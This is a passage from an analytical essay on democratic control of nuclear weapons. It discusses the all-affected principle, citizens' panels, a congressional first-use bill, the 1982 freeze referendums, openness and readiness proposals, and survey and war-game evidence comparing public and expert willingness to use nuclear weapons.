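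Much besides nuclear weapons would fail the all-affected principle. Greenhouse gases from the United States and China change the climate of countries whose citizens vote in neither. When the US Federal Reserve raises interest rates, it can push up the cost of debt in Africa and Latin America. A government that allows dangerous research on viruses puts people on other continents at risk. The political philosopher Robert Goodin, whose work van Buuren cites, argued in 2007 that if the principle includes everyone whom a decision might affect, it gives practically everyone in the world a vote on practically everything.

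A defender could reply that the size of the effect matters. People might deserve a say in proportion to what they stand to lose, and a person who could starve after a nuclear war has more at stake than one whose loan becomes a little more expensive. Decisions about nuclear weapons would then be among those that most need a wider public, but so would decisions about climate policy and about any other technology that could kill people across the world. The argument would therefore support the claim that nuclear weapons are an extreme case of a common problem, but not the stronger claim that they are uniquely undemocratic.

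The all-subjected principle avoids some of these consequences. Emissions harm foreigners but are not threats meant to change their behaviour, so they do not count as coercion in van Buuren's sense. But conventional armies, blockades and economic sanctions do count as coercion. If foreigners must have a vote on every threat that might coerce them, no country can run an ordinary defence policy democratically, because an enemy's citizens would be entitled to help decide whether to deter their own government.

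This also conflicts with van Buuren's earlier treatment of democracy as mainly a domestic arrangement. There she says that a foreign policy is legitimate if a country's own citizens control it and it leaves them able to go on governing themselves, and that this standard does not even oblige a state to abhor the use of nuclear weapons. If that standard is sufficient, denying foreigners a vote may be a grave injustice, but it is not a failure of democracy within the nuclear-armed state. If it is not sufficient, the public of a single country also cannot legitimately decide other matters that seriously affect foreigners, and nuclear weapons are no longer a special case. She needs to apply one standard throughout, whether domestic or global.

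Applied consistently, the all-affected principle also raises doubts about disarmament by a single country. If the United States gave up its nuclear weapons, people in Poland, South Korea and Japan might become safer or much less safe, and they would have had no vote on that either. The principle is therefore an objection to who makes the decision, whatever they decide. One difference in favour of disarmament is that it would end an existing threat to people who never agreed to it.

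Only some kind of world institution could include everyone with a stake in the decision. Deudney writes that nuclear war is "too important to be left to states". He wants a federal world order with strong arms control but no powerful central government, because a world state could become a tyranny. In *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma*, Craig objects that Russia, China and other illiberal powers would see such an order as American domination and reject it. He would instead give a world government a monopoly on nuclear weapons, though he accepts that states would refuse to join one dominated by a single country.

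The nearest attempt at democratic control was a 1946 American proposal for an international agency to control atomic energy. It failed because neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would give up its atomic programme without complete certainty that the other could not cheat. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff said that even a 99 percent guarantee was not enough. At that time only the United States had the bomb, and it had very few.

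## Proposals to bring nuclear decisions under democratic control

Reformers argue that citizens could gain control over many nuclear decisions, though they do not expect citizens to vote on a launch while missiles are in the air. Van Buuren doubts that full control is possible but agrees that partial control is. Some of the reformers' proposals deal with decisions that take months or years, such as how many weapons to keep. Others would slow down or divide the decision to use nuclear weapons first.

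### A thousand citizens for a year

Dahl's own proposal was the minipopulus. He suggested the basic idea in *After the Revolution?* (1970), applied it to nuclear weapons in a 1985 book, summarised that version in *Sketches for a Democratic Utopia* (1987) and described the idea again in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989).

The minipopulus would consist of about a thousand citizens chosen at random, who would serve for a year before another thousand replaced them. They would work on one important issue and meet by telecommunications, so nobody would have to move. A committee of scholars would advise them and supervise their staff. In the 1989 version, the citizens could also hold hearings and commission research. At the end of the year, they would rank the main policy options. They could not make law, but officials who disagreed with their ranking would have to explain why.

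This would suit nuclear decisions that can wait a year, such as how large the arsenal should be or whether to promise no first use. It could also consider the choice Dahl describes between a strategy that makes war less likely and one that makes war less deadly, since that choice depends on how people value the outcomes.

Dahl wanted a thousand members because a small random group can easily misrepresent the public. Suppose 55 percent of citizens would favour a promise of no first use if they had all studied the question for a year. In random panels of *n* people, the share in favour would average 55 percent, with a standard deviation of √(0.55 × 0.45 / *n*). For a panel of 1,000, that is about 1.6 percentage points, and fewer than half the members would favour the promise in less than one draw in a thousand. For a panel of 50, it is about 7 points, and this would happen in about one draw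 in five.

Most real panels are closer to the smaller size. In *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens' Assemblies*, Spada and Peixoto (2025) found that the median panel in a database kept by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had 40 members. Only six panels had more than 800. Dahl's full design, in which a thousand people would study nuclear strategy for a year, has not been tried.

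The arithmetic also assumes that members decide independently, but deliberation requires them to influence one another. Suppose the thousand members work in 50 groups of 20, and views within each group become somewhat alike. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the group size and *r* measures how alike views within a group become. If *r* is 0.1, an invented figure, the thousand members are worth about 345 independent ones. The chance that only a minority would favour the promise then rises to about 3 percent, still much lower than for a panel of 50.

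A larger panel does not help if the people who agree to serve differ from those who refuse. O'Flynn and Sood's *What Would Dahl Say?* examines 14 deliberative polls, in which a random sample of people usually meets for a weekend of discussion. On average, about three-quarters of the people invited did not attend, and those who did tended to know more than those who stayed away. A year's service would presumably put off many more. If 55 percent of the public supported a policy but only 45 percent of the people willing to serve did, a panel of a thousand would nearly always get the public's view wrong.

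Random selection also cannot determine who sets the agenda. When British Columbia asked a citizens' assembly to review its electoral system, the members could recommend a new system but could not change the number of seats in the legislature, which ruled out some alternatives. A defence ministry could similarly ask a panel to choose between two missile submarine designs without letting it reject both. Dahl's remedy was to have one minipopulus choose the issues and others study them.

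The advisers would also have considerable influence. Equality by Lot's *Citizens’ assemblies are open to manipulation* (2016) quotes O'Malley, who had helped run a citizens' jury and found that when the experts agreed, the jurors tended to follow them. Dahl admitted he worried about bringing guardianship back in the guise of democracy. He wanted professional associations and learned societies, rather than the government, to appoint the scholars who informed the public, and he wanted citizens to be able to require the scholars to address matters they had left out. This would make it harder for a government to choose friendly advisers, but it would not give independent scholars access to secret war plans, so on some questions they would know little more than the panel.

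Spada and Peixoto discuss a more basic objection from the political theorist Cristina Lafont, that panel members no longer represent everyone else's opinions once deliberation has changed their minds. Supporters reply that the panel is meant to show what the public would think if it were well informed. This answers the charge of misrepresentation, but the rest of the public still has to trust the panel's judgement, much as it now trusts officials. Dahl tried to reduce that problem by combining the panels with a public information service that would explain each issue at several levels of difficulty. He also kept the panels advisory, leaving the decisions to elected officials.

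The panel's power therefore comes mainly from officials' duty to explain why they reject its advice, and secrecy weakens that duty. An official who rejects advice on targets can claim to have classified reasons. That claim would be harder to make about a no-first-use pledge, because most of the arguments are already public.

### A vote in Congress before first use

Since 2016 Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu have repeatedly introduced a bill to end the president's power to order a nuclear first strike without Congress's approval. The latest version, the U.S. Senate's *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025* (2025), would ban federal spending on a first-use strike unless Congress had both declared war and expressly authorised the strike.

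Markey introduced the Senate bill with six co-sponsors on 22 January 2025, and Lieu introduced the House version the next day. The Senate bill went to the Foreign Relations Committee, and the House bill went to the committees on foreign affairs and the armed services. The wtfvote.us tracking page *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025* lists no later action on the House bill. Markey also drafted the ban as an amendment to the defence bill for the 2026 fiscal year. No version has become law, and the current bills will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them.

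A 2019 bill from Representative Adam Smith and Senator Elizabeth Warren would have made it U.S. policy never to use nuclear weapons first, whereas the Markey-Lieu bill would let Congress decide whether to allow first use in each case.

The Markey-Lieu bill defines first use as a nuclear attack made before the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff have confirmed to the president that "there has been a nuclear strike" on the United States, its territories or certain allies. Read literally, this definition would also stop a president from launching while enemy missiles were still in flight, because no strike would yet have happened. The definition also seems to require confirmation from two officials who might be dead after a strike on Washington. The sponsors could fix both problems by redrafting, but they would first have to decide whether to restrict launches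 on warning.

Opponents can object that the bill would weaken deterrence, because an enemy with a large conventional army might bet that Congress would never vote to use nuclear weapons to defend an ally. A public debate could also warn a nuclear-armed enemy that an attack was coming. Supporters can reply that first use allows more time than retaliation, and that Congress could authorise it when declaring war. An enemy could not safely predict how Congress would vote after an invasion of an ally.

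Requiring the consent of a small committee of congressional leaders would be faster and easier to keep secret than a vote of the full Congress, but it would exclude most members and might be unconstitutional. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let one chamber of Congress overrule an executive decision, because legislative acts must pass both chambers and go to the president. A committee veto would face the same challenge, although its defenders could argue that Congress's power to declare war makes this case different.

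A president might also ignore the law. Kennette Benedict, a nuclear policy specialist who supports the bill, admitted this in a 2016 essay for the Ploughshares Fund, a foundation that works to reduce nuclear dangers. She answered only that breaking the law would further damage public trust in government.

The 2026 war with Iran shows why this matters. Both chambers of Congress passed a resolution directing President Trump to withdraw American forces from the fighting, but the war continued. By September, campaigners were urging Congress to sue Trump, according to Common Dreams' *We Are in a Constitutional Crisis* (2026). *Congress Failed Again to Stop Trump's Iran War* (Hurowitz, 2026) reports that after another attempt to stop the war failed in the Senate that month, the advocacy group NIAC Action sued to have the war declared unconstitutional.

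The war also raised the question of first use. In *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'*, Slovic and McDermott (2026) warned in May that the war had increased the risk of an unwise nuclear attack by the president. In June Trump spoke of an "ultimate alternative, hopefully never to be used again", and on 15 October he said he would not use nuclear weapons against Iran. Later that month more than 200 groups asked Congress to state that it did not authorise the use of nuclear weapons, as Common Dreams' *200+ Global Groups Implore Congress to Prevent Trump Nuclear Attack on Iran* reported.

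Congress's failure to stop the war is only partial evidence about the Markey-Lieu bill. Orlando Advocate's *Civil Society Groups to House* quotes a letter from more than 40 campaign groups that identifies the Iran measure as H. Con. Res. 86, a concurrent resolution. Such resolutions do not go to the president for signature, and their legal force has been doubtful since *Chadha*. A ban on spending would be an ordinary statute, binding the armed forces as well as the president. An officer who received an unauthorised order for a first strike would therefore have a clear legal reason to refuse. At present the officer could rely only on the laws of armed conflict, which require a much harder judgement about targets and proportionality.

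The stronger measure is also harder to pass, because a president could veto it and Congress would then need a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override the veto. A president willing to sign it would probably be less likely than most to order a first strike, but the law would also bind that president's successors.

### The freeze referendums of 1982

Citizens have voted directly on nuclear policy on a large scale at least once. Around 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher, argued that peace campaigners would win far more support if they asked both superpowers, not just the United States, to stop the arms race. Her four-page "Call to Halt the Arms Race" led to the nuclear freeze campaign. Common Dreams' *Framing Matters* (2012), an admiring account, describes how hundreds of organisations worked to put the freeze on local ballots.

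Wisconsin held the first statewide vote on a nuclear freeze on 14 September 1982 and approved it. Nine more states voted on 2 November, and The Christian Science Monitor's *A strong vote for nuclear freeze* reported that only Arizona appeared to be rejecting it. Jagoda (1982), in *Nuclear freeze referendum OK'd in eight states*, counted victories in the other eight states, the District of Columbia and 29 cities and counties, by an average of 60 percent to 40. He called it the largest referendum in American history. The Common Dreams account says that a third of the electorate took part, but this can only be true of people who had the chance to vote, because even California cast only 7.4 million votes on the question.

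New Jersey approved the nuclear freeze with 66 percent of the vote, according to Ballotpedia's *New Jersey Public Question No. 1 (1982)*, while California approved it with 52 percent. The wording may explain part of the difference. California asked voters only whether to propose a verifiable freeze to the Soviet Union. New Jersey also asked whether to spend the money saved on human needs and tax reduction, according to the text reprinted in Macmillan's *The Nuclear Freeze Movement*. Whoever writes a ballot question has some influence over the answer, but the two states differed in other ways, so these results can't show how many votes the promise of tax cuts added.

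None of these votes could bind the federal government, and the United States has no procedure for a national referendum. New Jersey's measure directed a state official to send the result to the president and the leaders of Congress within twenty days, and California's required the governor to write a letter.

The campaign had more success in the House of Representatives. The Christian Science Monitor cited a CBS poll in which 55 percent of newly elected members favoured a freeze, compared with 49 percent of incumbents. In May 1983 the House passed a freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149. But the Senate did not pass it, Ronald Reagan's administration continued its build-up, and new American missiles began arriving in Western Europe that November. The superpowers never agreed to a freeze, but in 1987 they agreed to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500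 kilometres. This went further than a freeze for those weapons, though it left most of their arsenals in place.

Supporters and sceptics disagree about how much credit voters deserve for this. Benedict thinks that protests, books and films made nuclear arms control more urgent and helped to end the Cold War. *Living with the Bomb* (Page and Ogilvie-White, 2020) concludes more cautiously that mass action may have helped to start some arms control negotiations but did disappointingly little to limit arsenals. The more cautious view fits the dates better. The 1987 treaty came five years after the referendums and two years after Mikhail Gorbachev took power, and his policies explain it at least as well as the referendums do.

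Reagan opposed the freeze because he thought it would lock the United States into military inferiority. This was partly a factual claim, and voters could not see the classified assessments behind it. Supporters could reply that voters were choosing the general direction of policy, which does not require knowing every missile's accuracy. They could also reply that most of the measures called for a freeze that both sides could verify. But even a binding vote could only have made the American government propose a freeze, because the Soviet Union would still have had to agree.

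### Openness and lower readiness

Benedict ran the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* from 2005 to 2015. Early in her career, when she asked experts with security clearances about nuclear weapons, they would say that she would understand if she knew what they knew, but that they could not tell her. Foreign Policy in Focus' *Nuclear Weapons Are Not Only a Threat to Our Survival* quotes passages in which she bases her case on Dahl's argument against guardianship.

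Benedict wants the government to publish the number and readiness of its weapons, along with information about its war plans, including potential targets and the likely effects of attacking them. She also wants legislators and outside groups to take part in the nuclear posture review, in which each new administration sets out the role of nuclear weapons in its defence policy, so that people outside the executive have some influence before officials settle the policy. After reports in late 2026 that the Pentagon was revising its guidance to emphasise lower-yield battlefield weapons, Senators Markey and Jeff Merkley wrote to the defence secretary urging him to drop the plans, according to Common Dreams' *Democratic Senators Urge Hegseth to Dump 'Tactical' Nuclear Weapons Strategy*. Benedict's reform would have included legislators in the review itself.

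She also wants candidates to discuss nuclear weapons at every election, schools to teach the subject, and citizens to work with people in other nuclear-armed states. Universities, the media and civic groups would support former officials who speak out about the dangers. These measures would take years to have much effect, but they address a weakness of disclosure alone, which is that most people will never read a nuclear posture review.

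In a survey reported by Smeltz, Kafura and Weiner in *Majority in US Want to Learn More about Nuclear Policy*, most Americans said they wanted to know more about the subject. When respondents to a study by CISSM, a security research centre at the University of Maryland, learned the size of the American arsenal, nearly half said it was bigger than they had expected and one in eight said it was smaller.

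Many military planners would object to publishing targets, because an enemy could move or protect them. Without listing coordinates, a government could still disclose whether its plans include cities, for example, or publish an estimate of how many civilians would die in an attack on military bases alone. Citizens would then have much of what they need to answer Dahl's moral questions, while the exact plans and any bluffs stayed secret.

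Benedict's most practical proposal is to lower the weapons' readiness, even to the point of removing warheads from missiles and storing them separately. Preparing those missiles for a strike would then take hours or days, so a president could not launch them on impulse and would have time to consult others. Unlike a statute, this safeguard would not depend on the president obeying the law.

Separating warheads from missiles could make a crisis more dangerous. If two countries began reassembling their missiles, each might fear that the other would finish first, and the stored warheads would be tempting targets. Keeping some submarines at sea would reduce that fear, but if they remained ready to fire, a president could still use them for a quick first strike. Most of the gain in democratic control would therefore depend on slowing submarine launches too, by requiring a longer procedure or a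 second person's consent.

Benedict expects that a public that fully understood nuclear war would want nuclear weapons to have a much smaller role in policy. Better-informed citizens might disagree with her. Sukin, Rodriguez and Herzog note in *Rethinking the Deterrence-Disarmament Dichotomy* that some studies find Western publics willing to support nuclear strikes, while others find them in favour of abolition. The democratic case for openness does not depend on which view prevails, but people who support openness only as a route to disarmament may not get the result they want.

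### Abolition

Some critics think such reforms would leave the main problem unsolved, because one person or a few people could still start a war that nobody could stop. Van Buuren considers disarmament the only guarantee of a working democracy.

In 2017, after a ten-year campaign by the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, 122 countries voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined it. Back from the Brink's *Our Congressional Resolutions* (2025) describes two resolutions in Congress, H. Res. 317 and S. Res. 323, that urge the United States to lead an effort to eliminate nuclear weapons. Each would express the opinion of only one chamber, so neither would have legal force even if passed.

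The usual objection to abolition is that countries would still know how to build the bomb. One country could cheat, or a crisis could start a race to rebuild, whose winner would briefly be the only nuclear power. Abolitionists can answer that inspectors might detect the work and that rebuilding would take weeks or months, which would give legislatures time to debate. But a government that feared losing the race would have a strong reason to rebuild in secret, just as Attlee's government developed Britain's first bomb in secret. Inspectors would therefore need access to laboratories and military sites, and the public would need to see what they found.

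Abolition would also have to be decided democratically to be a democratic remedy. South Africa built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them, both in secret, before President F. W. de Klerk disclosed the program to parliament in 1993. The white minority government that made both decisions had denied most South Africans a vote. Disarmament meant later governments never had to decide whether to use the weapons, but the public had no say in giving them up.

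## Whether citizens would decide better than experts

Lippmann thought mass opinion was too warlike during wars, and Allen feared in 1948 that the public would push a reluctant president into using atomic weapons. Benedict, by contrast, expects that a public who understood nuclear war would want nuclear weapons to matter much less. Researchers have tested parts of both predictions, mostly by asking people what they would do in an imaginary war.

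Most of this research measures restraint, meaning unwillingness to launch. Restraint isn't the same as good judgement, since a country whose citizens would never retaliate might be easier to attack. But few people on either side of this dispute would defend destroying a city in a first strike, so if the public readily approved of such a strike, it would seriously weaken the case for democratic control.

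### Americans and a nuclear strike on Iran

The political scientist Nina Tannenwald has argued that a "nuclear taboo", a shared belief that using nuclear weapons is illegitimate and immoral, helps to explain why nobody has used them since 1945. If most citizens hold this belief, giving them more control should make nuclear war less likely. *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino 2013) tested whether people hold it with a survey experiment, in which researchers give randomly chosen groups slightly different versions of a story to see how the changes affect their answers.

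In one study, Americans showed only a weak aversion to using nuclear weapons. They were much more willing to use them when the weapons had a better chance than conventional bombs of destroying an important target. Those who opposed using them seemed mainly to fear that other countries would follow the example and attack the United States or its allies. That fear is sensible, but it is a judgement about consequences that could change in a different scenario.

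Older polls showed approval of the bombing of Hiroshima falling since 1945, which seemed more encouraging, but none of them made respondents choose between bombing civilians and losing large numbers of American soldiers in an invasion (Stanford News, 2017). Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, put that choice to a representative sample of Americans in July 2015. Respondents read an invented news story in which Iran attacked an American warship in the Persian Gulf and Congress declared war. The president could send troops to march on Tehran and lose about 20,000 American lives, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city.

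According to The Harvard Crimson (2017), Sagan told a Harvard audience that 60 percent of respondents supported a strike that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians. Almost 60 percent still approved when the expected toll was two million. The number of civilians killed for each American soldier saved had risen from 5 to 100, with no statistically significant change in approval.

It is easier to approve of a president's decision than to choose it oneself. *Atomic responsiveness* (Smetana, Sukin and colleagues, 2025) reports that fewer people preferred the nuclear strike to the invasion than approved of the strike, though those who preferred it were still more than half. Even so, *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War*, in War on the Rocks, concluded that nobody should count on the public to restrain a bellicose president.

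Americans are not unusual in their willingness to use nuclear weapons. *Kettles of Hawks* (Dill, Sagan and Valentino, 2022) reports a survey experiment in the United States, Britain, France and Israel. Israelis were the most willing to use nuclear weapons, the French and Americans were about equally willing, and the British were consistently the least willing. In each country, a majority or near majority would support nuclear use when it was more effective than the conventional alternative. Support fell as civilian deaths rose, but few respondents treated nuclear use or attacks on civilians as absolutely forbidden.

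NSC-68, a 1950 strategy paper of the National Security Council, predicted that Americans would probably rally behind a nuclear war against the Soviet Union, while a larger proportion of Western Europeans than of Americans would doubt that it was just (quoted in Schwartz 2024). Schwartz tested whether people judge a foreign country's nuclear attack more harshly than their own country's by giving Americans and Indians scenarios in which only the attacking country varied. He reported in Lawfare that support was no lower when an allied or partner country carried out the attack, and that between 37 and 54 percent approved of such an attack.

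None of the targets in Schwartz's scenarios had nuclear weapons, and neither did Iran in Sagan and Valentino's scenario. Respondents therefore did not have to consider whether their own cities would be destroyed in return. The results are good evidence about a war like the one against Japan in 1945, where only one side had the bomb, but much weaker evidence about how the public would want to treat Russia or China.

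### How easily the answers change

Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026), in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, examined the Iran scenario more closely by giving 14 versions of it to 2,957 American adults in the autumn of 2024. If the ground war continued, 100, 1,000, 8,000, 20,000 or 40,000 American soldiers were expected to die, though one pair of versions gave no number. In most versions the bomb would save all of these soldiers and kill either 100,000 or two million Iranian civilians.

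Support for the strike grew as more American lives were at stake, and people who had opposed nuclear use became more accepting of it. Support for the larger strike was significant even when it would save only 100 soldiers, with 20,000 civilians killed for each soldier saved. Support fell when the story described the war's consequences as political tension and public opposition, without mentioning American deaths.

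One pair of versions tested whether people value lives by the number saved. A strike reduced American deaths from 8,000 to zero in one version and from 20,000 to 12,000 in the other. Both strikes saved 8,000 soldiers, but fewer people supported the one that left 12,000 to die. Slovic and colleagues had predicted this from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses, in which each additional life counts for less as the total rises.

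They also asked respondents to choose again with both strikes on the list. They expected the bomb that would kill 100,000 people to look better beside one that would kill two million. They conclude that people appalled by a strike may come to accept it as a lesser evil. This matters for a president as well as for voters, because the book of strike options that an aide carries presents plans side by side. An officer could make one plan seem moderate by adding a far more destructive one.

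The sample was not representative of the country. The researchers recruited roughly equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats through an online platform that pays people to take surveys, and about 85 percent of the participants had at least some college education. The comparisons between versions are still informative because the researchers assigned the versions at random, but the levels of support may differ from those in the whole population.

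Smetana and colleagues review several other experiments that found less support for nuclear strikes. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery used the Iran scenario again but reminded respondents of the ethical and legal rules against targeting civilians, and support for bombing the city fell. Support also fell when Lisa Koch and Matthew Wells vividly described what a nuclear explosion does to people. David Allison, Stephen Herzog and Jiyoung Ko found little support among Americans, Japanese and South Koreans for nuclear strikes on North Korea, whether as first use or as retaliation. North Korea has nuclear weapons and could use them against its neighbours, so this result supports the suspicion that the Iran scenario exaggerates how willing people are to use the bomb in general.

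Some repeat studies have therefore also found high figures, but the figures have not held up under every change of target or wording. Sukin and her co-authors likewise found that publics do not hold categorical views of nuclear weapons. German opinion changed after Russia invaded Ukraine, according to War on the Rocks. The share of Germans who thought the American weapons in their country helped to deter attack rose from just under 40 percent in 2020 to around 60 percent in 2022. Support for removing the weapons fell sharply that year and then partly recovered. This looks like the pattern Page and Shapiro found in American polls, where opinion responds to events.

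Defenders of guardianship can argue that a public whose answer depends on the wording should not decide anything so important. But officials' answers may depend on wording too, as the disease puzzle suggests. The experiments also suggest that some support for nuclear strikes comes from people not picturing the results, and information can correct that. We cannot tell from the experiments which influence would be stronger in a crisis, when citizens might hear about dying soldiers every hour and very little about the people in the target city.

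Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object to the whole approach because the scenarios are fictitious and remove the real political stakes. They designed an experiment around Donald Trump's statements about nuclear weapons before the 2016 election, when respondents had a party and a candidate to care about. *Nuclear Shibboleths* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that this literature makes it harder to understand why states have not used nuclear weapons. Respondents also answer in private and never have to defend their choice, whereas a leader who ordered a strike would have to justify it to allies, officers and voters. These objections weaken any prediction of what Americans would demand in a real war, but they don't overturn the finding that many people will approve a strike when given a few minutes and a simple choice.

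### What officials did in war games

Comparable evidence about leaders is scarce, because no leader since Truman has ordered a nuclear attack. In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, Pauly (2018) used the records of 26 political-military war games that the American government held between 1958 and 1972. Senior officials and officers played the governments in an invented crisis and then discussed the reasons for their actions. The players generally chose not to launch.

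Some participants were later involved in real crises. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Pentagon official John McNaughton remarked on how realistic the economist Thomas Schelling's games had been, but players in a game know that nobody will die.

Pauly searched the records for the reasons players gave, and Ludvik (2019) lists the results in *Article Review 120*, a detailed assessment of Pauly's work. Players mentioned fear of retaliation in twelve games, a lack of military usefulness in nine and damage to their country's reputation in eight. They mentioned ethics in only three games and the danger of setting a precedent in one. In a game called DETEX, the designers tried to make small nuclear weapons as attractive as possible, but the players still could not see how using them would deter further attacks.

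Ludvik considers about a quarter of Pauly's classifications debatable. In a 1972 game, for example, players said that nuclear weapons had no real role in the limited fighting they faced and that using them might cause escalation. Pauly counted this only as fear of retaliation, though it was also a judgement about military usefulness. Restraint in a minor crisis would not be very impressive, and many of the published scenario descriptions are only a few words long, so readers cannot tell whether the players had much reason to consider nuclear weapons.

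The most useful comparison here is with Stanford undergraduates, who played similar games in the 1960s and were much less cautious than the officials. But they differ from officials in age as well as expertise, and they poorly represent citizens as a whole.

Officials' silence about ethics fits Dahl's suspicion that nuclear specialists avoid moral questions. It could also mean that the officials had moral objections but put them in the practical language their colleagues expected. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a history of war games at the Rand Corporation in the 1950s, partly supports the second explanation. Many of the people at Rand had fled or lived through the Second World War, and few treated nuclear war lightly. Their thinking also depended on whether they saw nuclear war as possible, probable or almost inevitable, so people with the same moral concerns could reach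 different conclusions.

Players' restraint in the games Pauly studied also does not guarantee restraint in other games. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Nuclear War Games* (2024) discusses a classified 1983 American game whose players included the secretary of defense. Nuclear war escalated much faster than they expected. One game is little evidence of how often this would happen, but it shows that senior officials can lose control of a war they believe they can manage.

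### Officials and voters answering the same questions

Comparing citizens and experts directly requires giving both groups the same scenario. In *Elite-Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons*, Logan (2025) surveyed the American public before and after the war in Ukraine began, and a group of American military officers and strategists after it began. The officers and strategists were significantly more reluctant to use nuclear weapons than the public. Citizens who knew more about nuclear weapons or cared more about the issue were also less willing to use them.

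This is the best evidence for the guardians' case, but it also suggests that informing citizens could close much of the gap, if knowledge makes them more cautious. However, Logan did not randomly assign people to become well informed. People who follow nuclear issues may have been more cautious to begin with, so teaching others the same facts might change their views less than the comparison implies.

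Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf (2024) found strong evidence that politicians and voters differ in Britain as well. In *Elite-public gaps in support for nuclear and chemical strikes*, they put a hypothetical scenario to representative samples of citizens and members of Parliament.

German surveys show more common ground between citizens and politicians. Smetana and Michal Onderco have surveyed German citizens and parliamentarians about NATO's nuclear arrangements, including in their study *Elite-public gaps in attitudes to nuclear weapons*. Another article from this research, summarised in *New paper published in European Security*, used surveys of 2,020 citizens and 101 members of the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament. The summary reports scepticism about the military usefulness of American nuclear weapons in Germany and an aversion to using them. Many in both groups also supported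 removing the weapons as part of an arms control agreement. Germany cannot order a nuclear launch on its own, so neither group was describing a decision it might have to make.

Officials pay attention to polls, although these comparisons treat officials and the public as separate. Smetana and colleagues asked British parliamentarians and American and British government employees to imagine advising the president or prime minister. In one scenario, Iran had used nerve agents against American or British bases and killed about 4,700 troops and 6,100 local civilians. Participants could recommend a limited nuclear strike or a large conventional one. Some read that 81 percent of the public would support a nuclear response, while others read that public support was low. Those who read that support was high were significantly more willing to back the nuclear strike.

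Public opinion had a weaker effect when North Korea had already broken the taboo by launching a nuclear attack. In that scenario, it influenced British government employees but had no statistically significant effect on British parliamentarians or American employees.

Allen's worry in 1948 therefore has some experimental support, because an eager public can make officials more willing to use nuclear weapons first. This complicates the case for excluding citizens from the decision, because officials would still guess what voters want, and a hasty poll could influence them more than a careful public debate would. The experiment is also consistent with the reverse, that a public firmly opposed to first use would restrain officials considering it.

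### Experts as forecasters

Guardians are supposed to show restraint and also to understand what will happen next. Dahl doubted that specialists were much better than others at judging uncertain political outcomes, and the psychologist Philip Tetlock was beginning to test this when Dahl's book appeared.

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock reported on 284 people who made their living commenting or advising on politics and economics. Over about twenty years they gave him tens of thousands of forecasts on questions such as whether a government would fall or a war would break out. As a group they did little better than they would have by giving every outcome the same probability, and they did worse than simple statistical rules. Specialists were hardly more accurate in their own fields than well-informed people from other fields. Experts who combined many ideas did better than those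 who relied on one big theory.

But the result does not favour the average citizen, because the undergraduates Tetlock tested, who had read short briefings on the same topics, did clearly worse than the experts. Being well informed helped a good deal, but further specialisation added very little. That fits Dahl's view that citizens need adequate information but not specialist knowledge, though the short briefings were evidently not adequate.

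Tetlock later identified amateurs who were unusually good at forecasting. Between 2011 and 2015, his team entered thousands of volunteers in a forecasting tournament run by a research agency of the American intelligence services. The best 2 percent, whom he called superforecasters, reportedly outperformed intelligence analysts who could read classified information. Their results showed that credentials and access to secrets are a poor guide to who forecasts well. But superforecasters were chosen for their record, so a government that relied on them would still be relying on a few people of proven skill.

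A forecasting record is also hard to build for nuclear war. The tournament's questions usually had an answer within a year, so forecasters could learn from their mistakes. No one has a record of predicting whether a limited nuclear exchange would escalate, because no such exchange has happened.

Officers showed a more practical kind of expertise during a false alarm on 9 November 1979, when computers at the headquarters of North American air defence and at other American command centres displayed a large Soviet missile attack. Fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, the latter without the president. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles and concluded within minutes that the alarm was false. Software that simulated an attack had fed its data into the live warning system.

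Trained people stopped the error in time, which no panel of citizens could have done, but trained people had also caused it by building and running a system in which an exercise could be mistaken for a war. Finding such faults takes months, and outsiders can help. After more false alarms in 1980, Senators Barry Goldwater and Gary Hart investigated and reported 147 alarms in eighteen months serious enough for officers to evaluate as possible attacks. The case supports letting specialists interpret warnings, but not letting them decide without outside scrutiny how much risk of a mistaken launch the country should run.

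### Citizens with time and information

Respondents to the Iran surveys read a news story and answered within a few minutes. Two governments have given citizens weeks to study a nuclear question, though in both cases it concerned civilian nuclear power, not weapons.

In 2017 South Korea had to decide whether to finish two reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, which were nearly 30 percent complete. President Moon Jae-in had promised during his campaign to cancel them. His government suspended the work and appointed a committee, chaired by a former Supreme Court judge, to organise a public deliberation. The committee polled about 20,000 people and selected 500 of those willing to take part, so that the group matched those polled in age, sex and opinion on the reactors. For about a month they studied written material and online lectures, and 471 of them completed a final three-day meeting in October.

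In the initial poll, 36.6 percent wanted to resume construction, 27.6 percent wanted to stop it and 35.8 percent were undecided. At the end, 59.5 percent of the panel wanted to resume and 40.5 percent wanted to stop. The panel also took a factual quiz several times, and its average score more than doubled. The government accepted the result and resumed construction.

Yet 53.2 percent of the same panel wanted South Korea to reduce its reliance on nuclear power. Many members evidently thought it made sense to finish reactors on which the country had already spent heavily but to build fewer in future, although campaigners on both sides had linked the two questions.

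Many nuclear engineers objected to the process because they thought laypeople should not settle a technical question. Opponents of the reactors complained that the industry and state-funded institutes had far more money and staff to make their case. The two sides also fought over the wording of the briefing materials. People who lived near the site had no special place on the panel, although they would bear most of the risk. The process had no comparison group, so nobody can say exactly how much of the change came from deliberation rather than from the public campaign going on at the same time.

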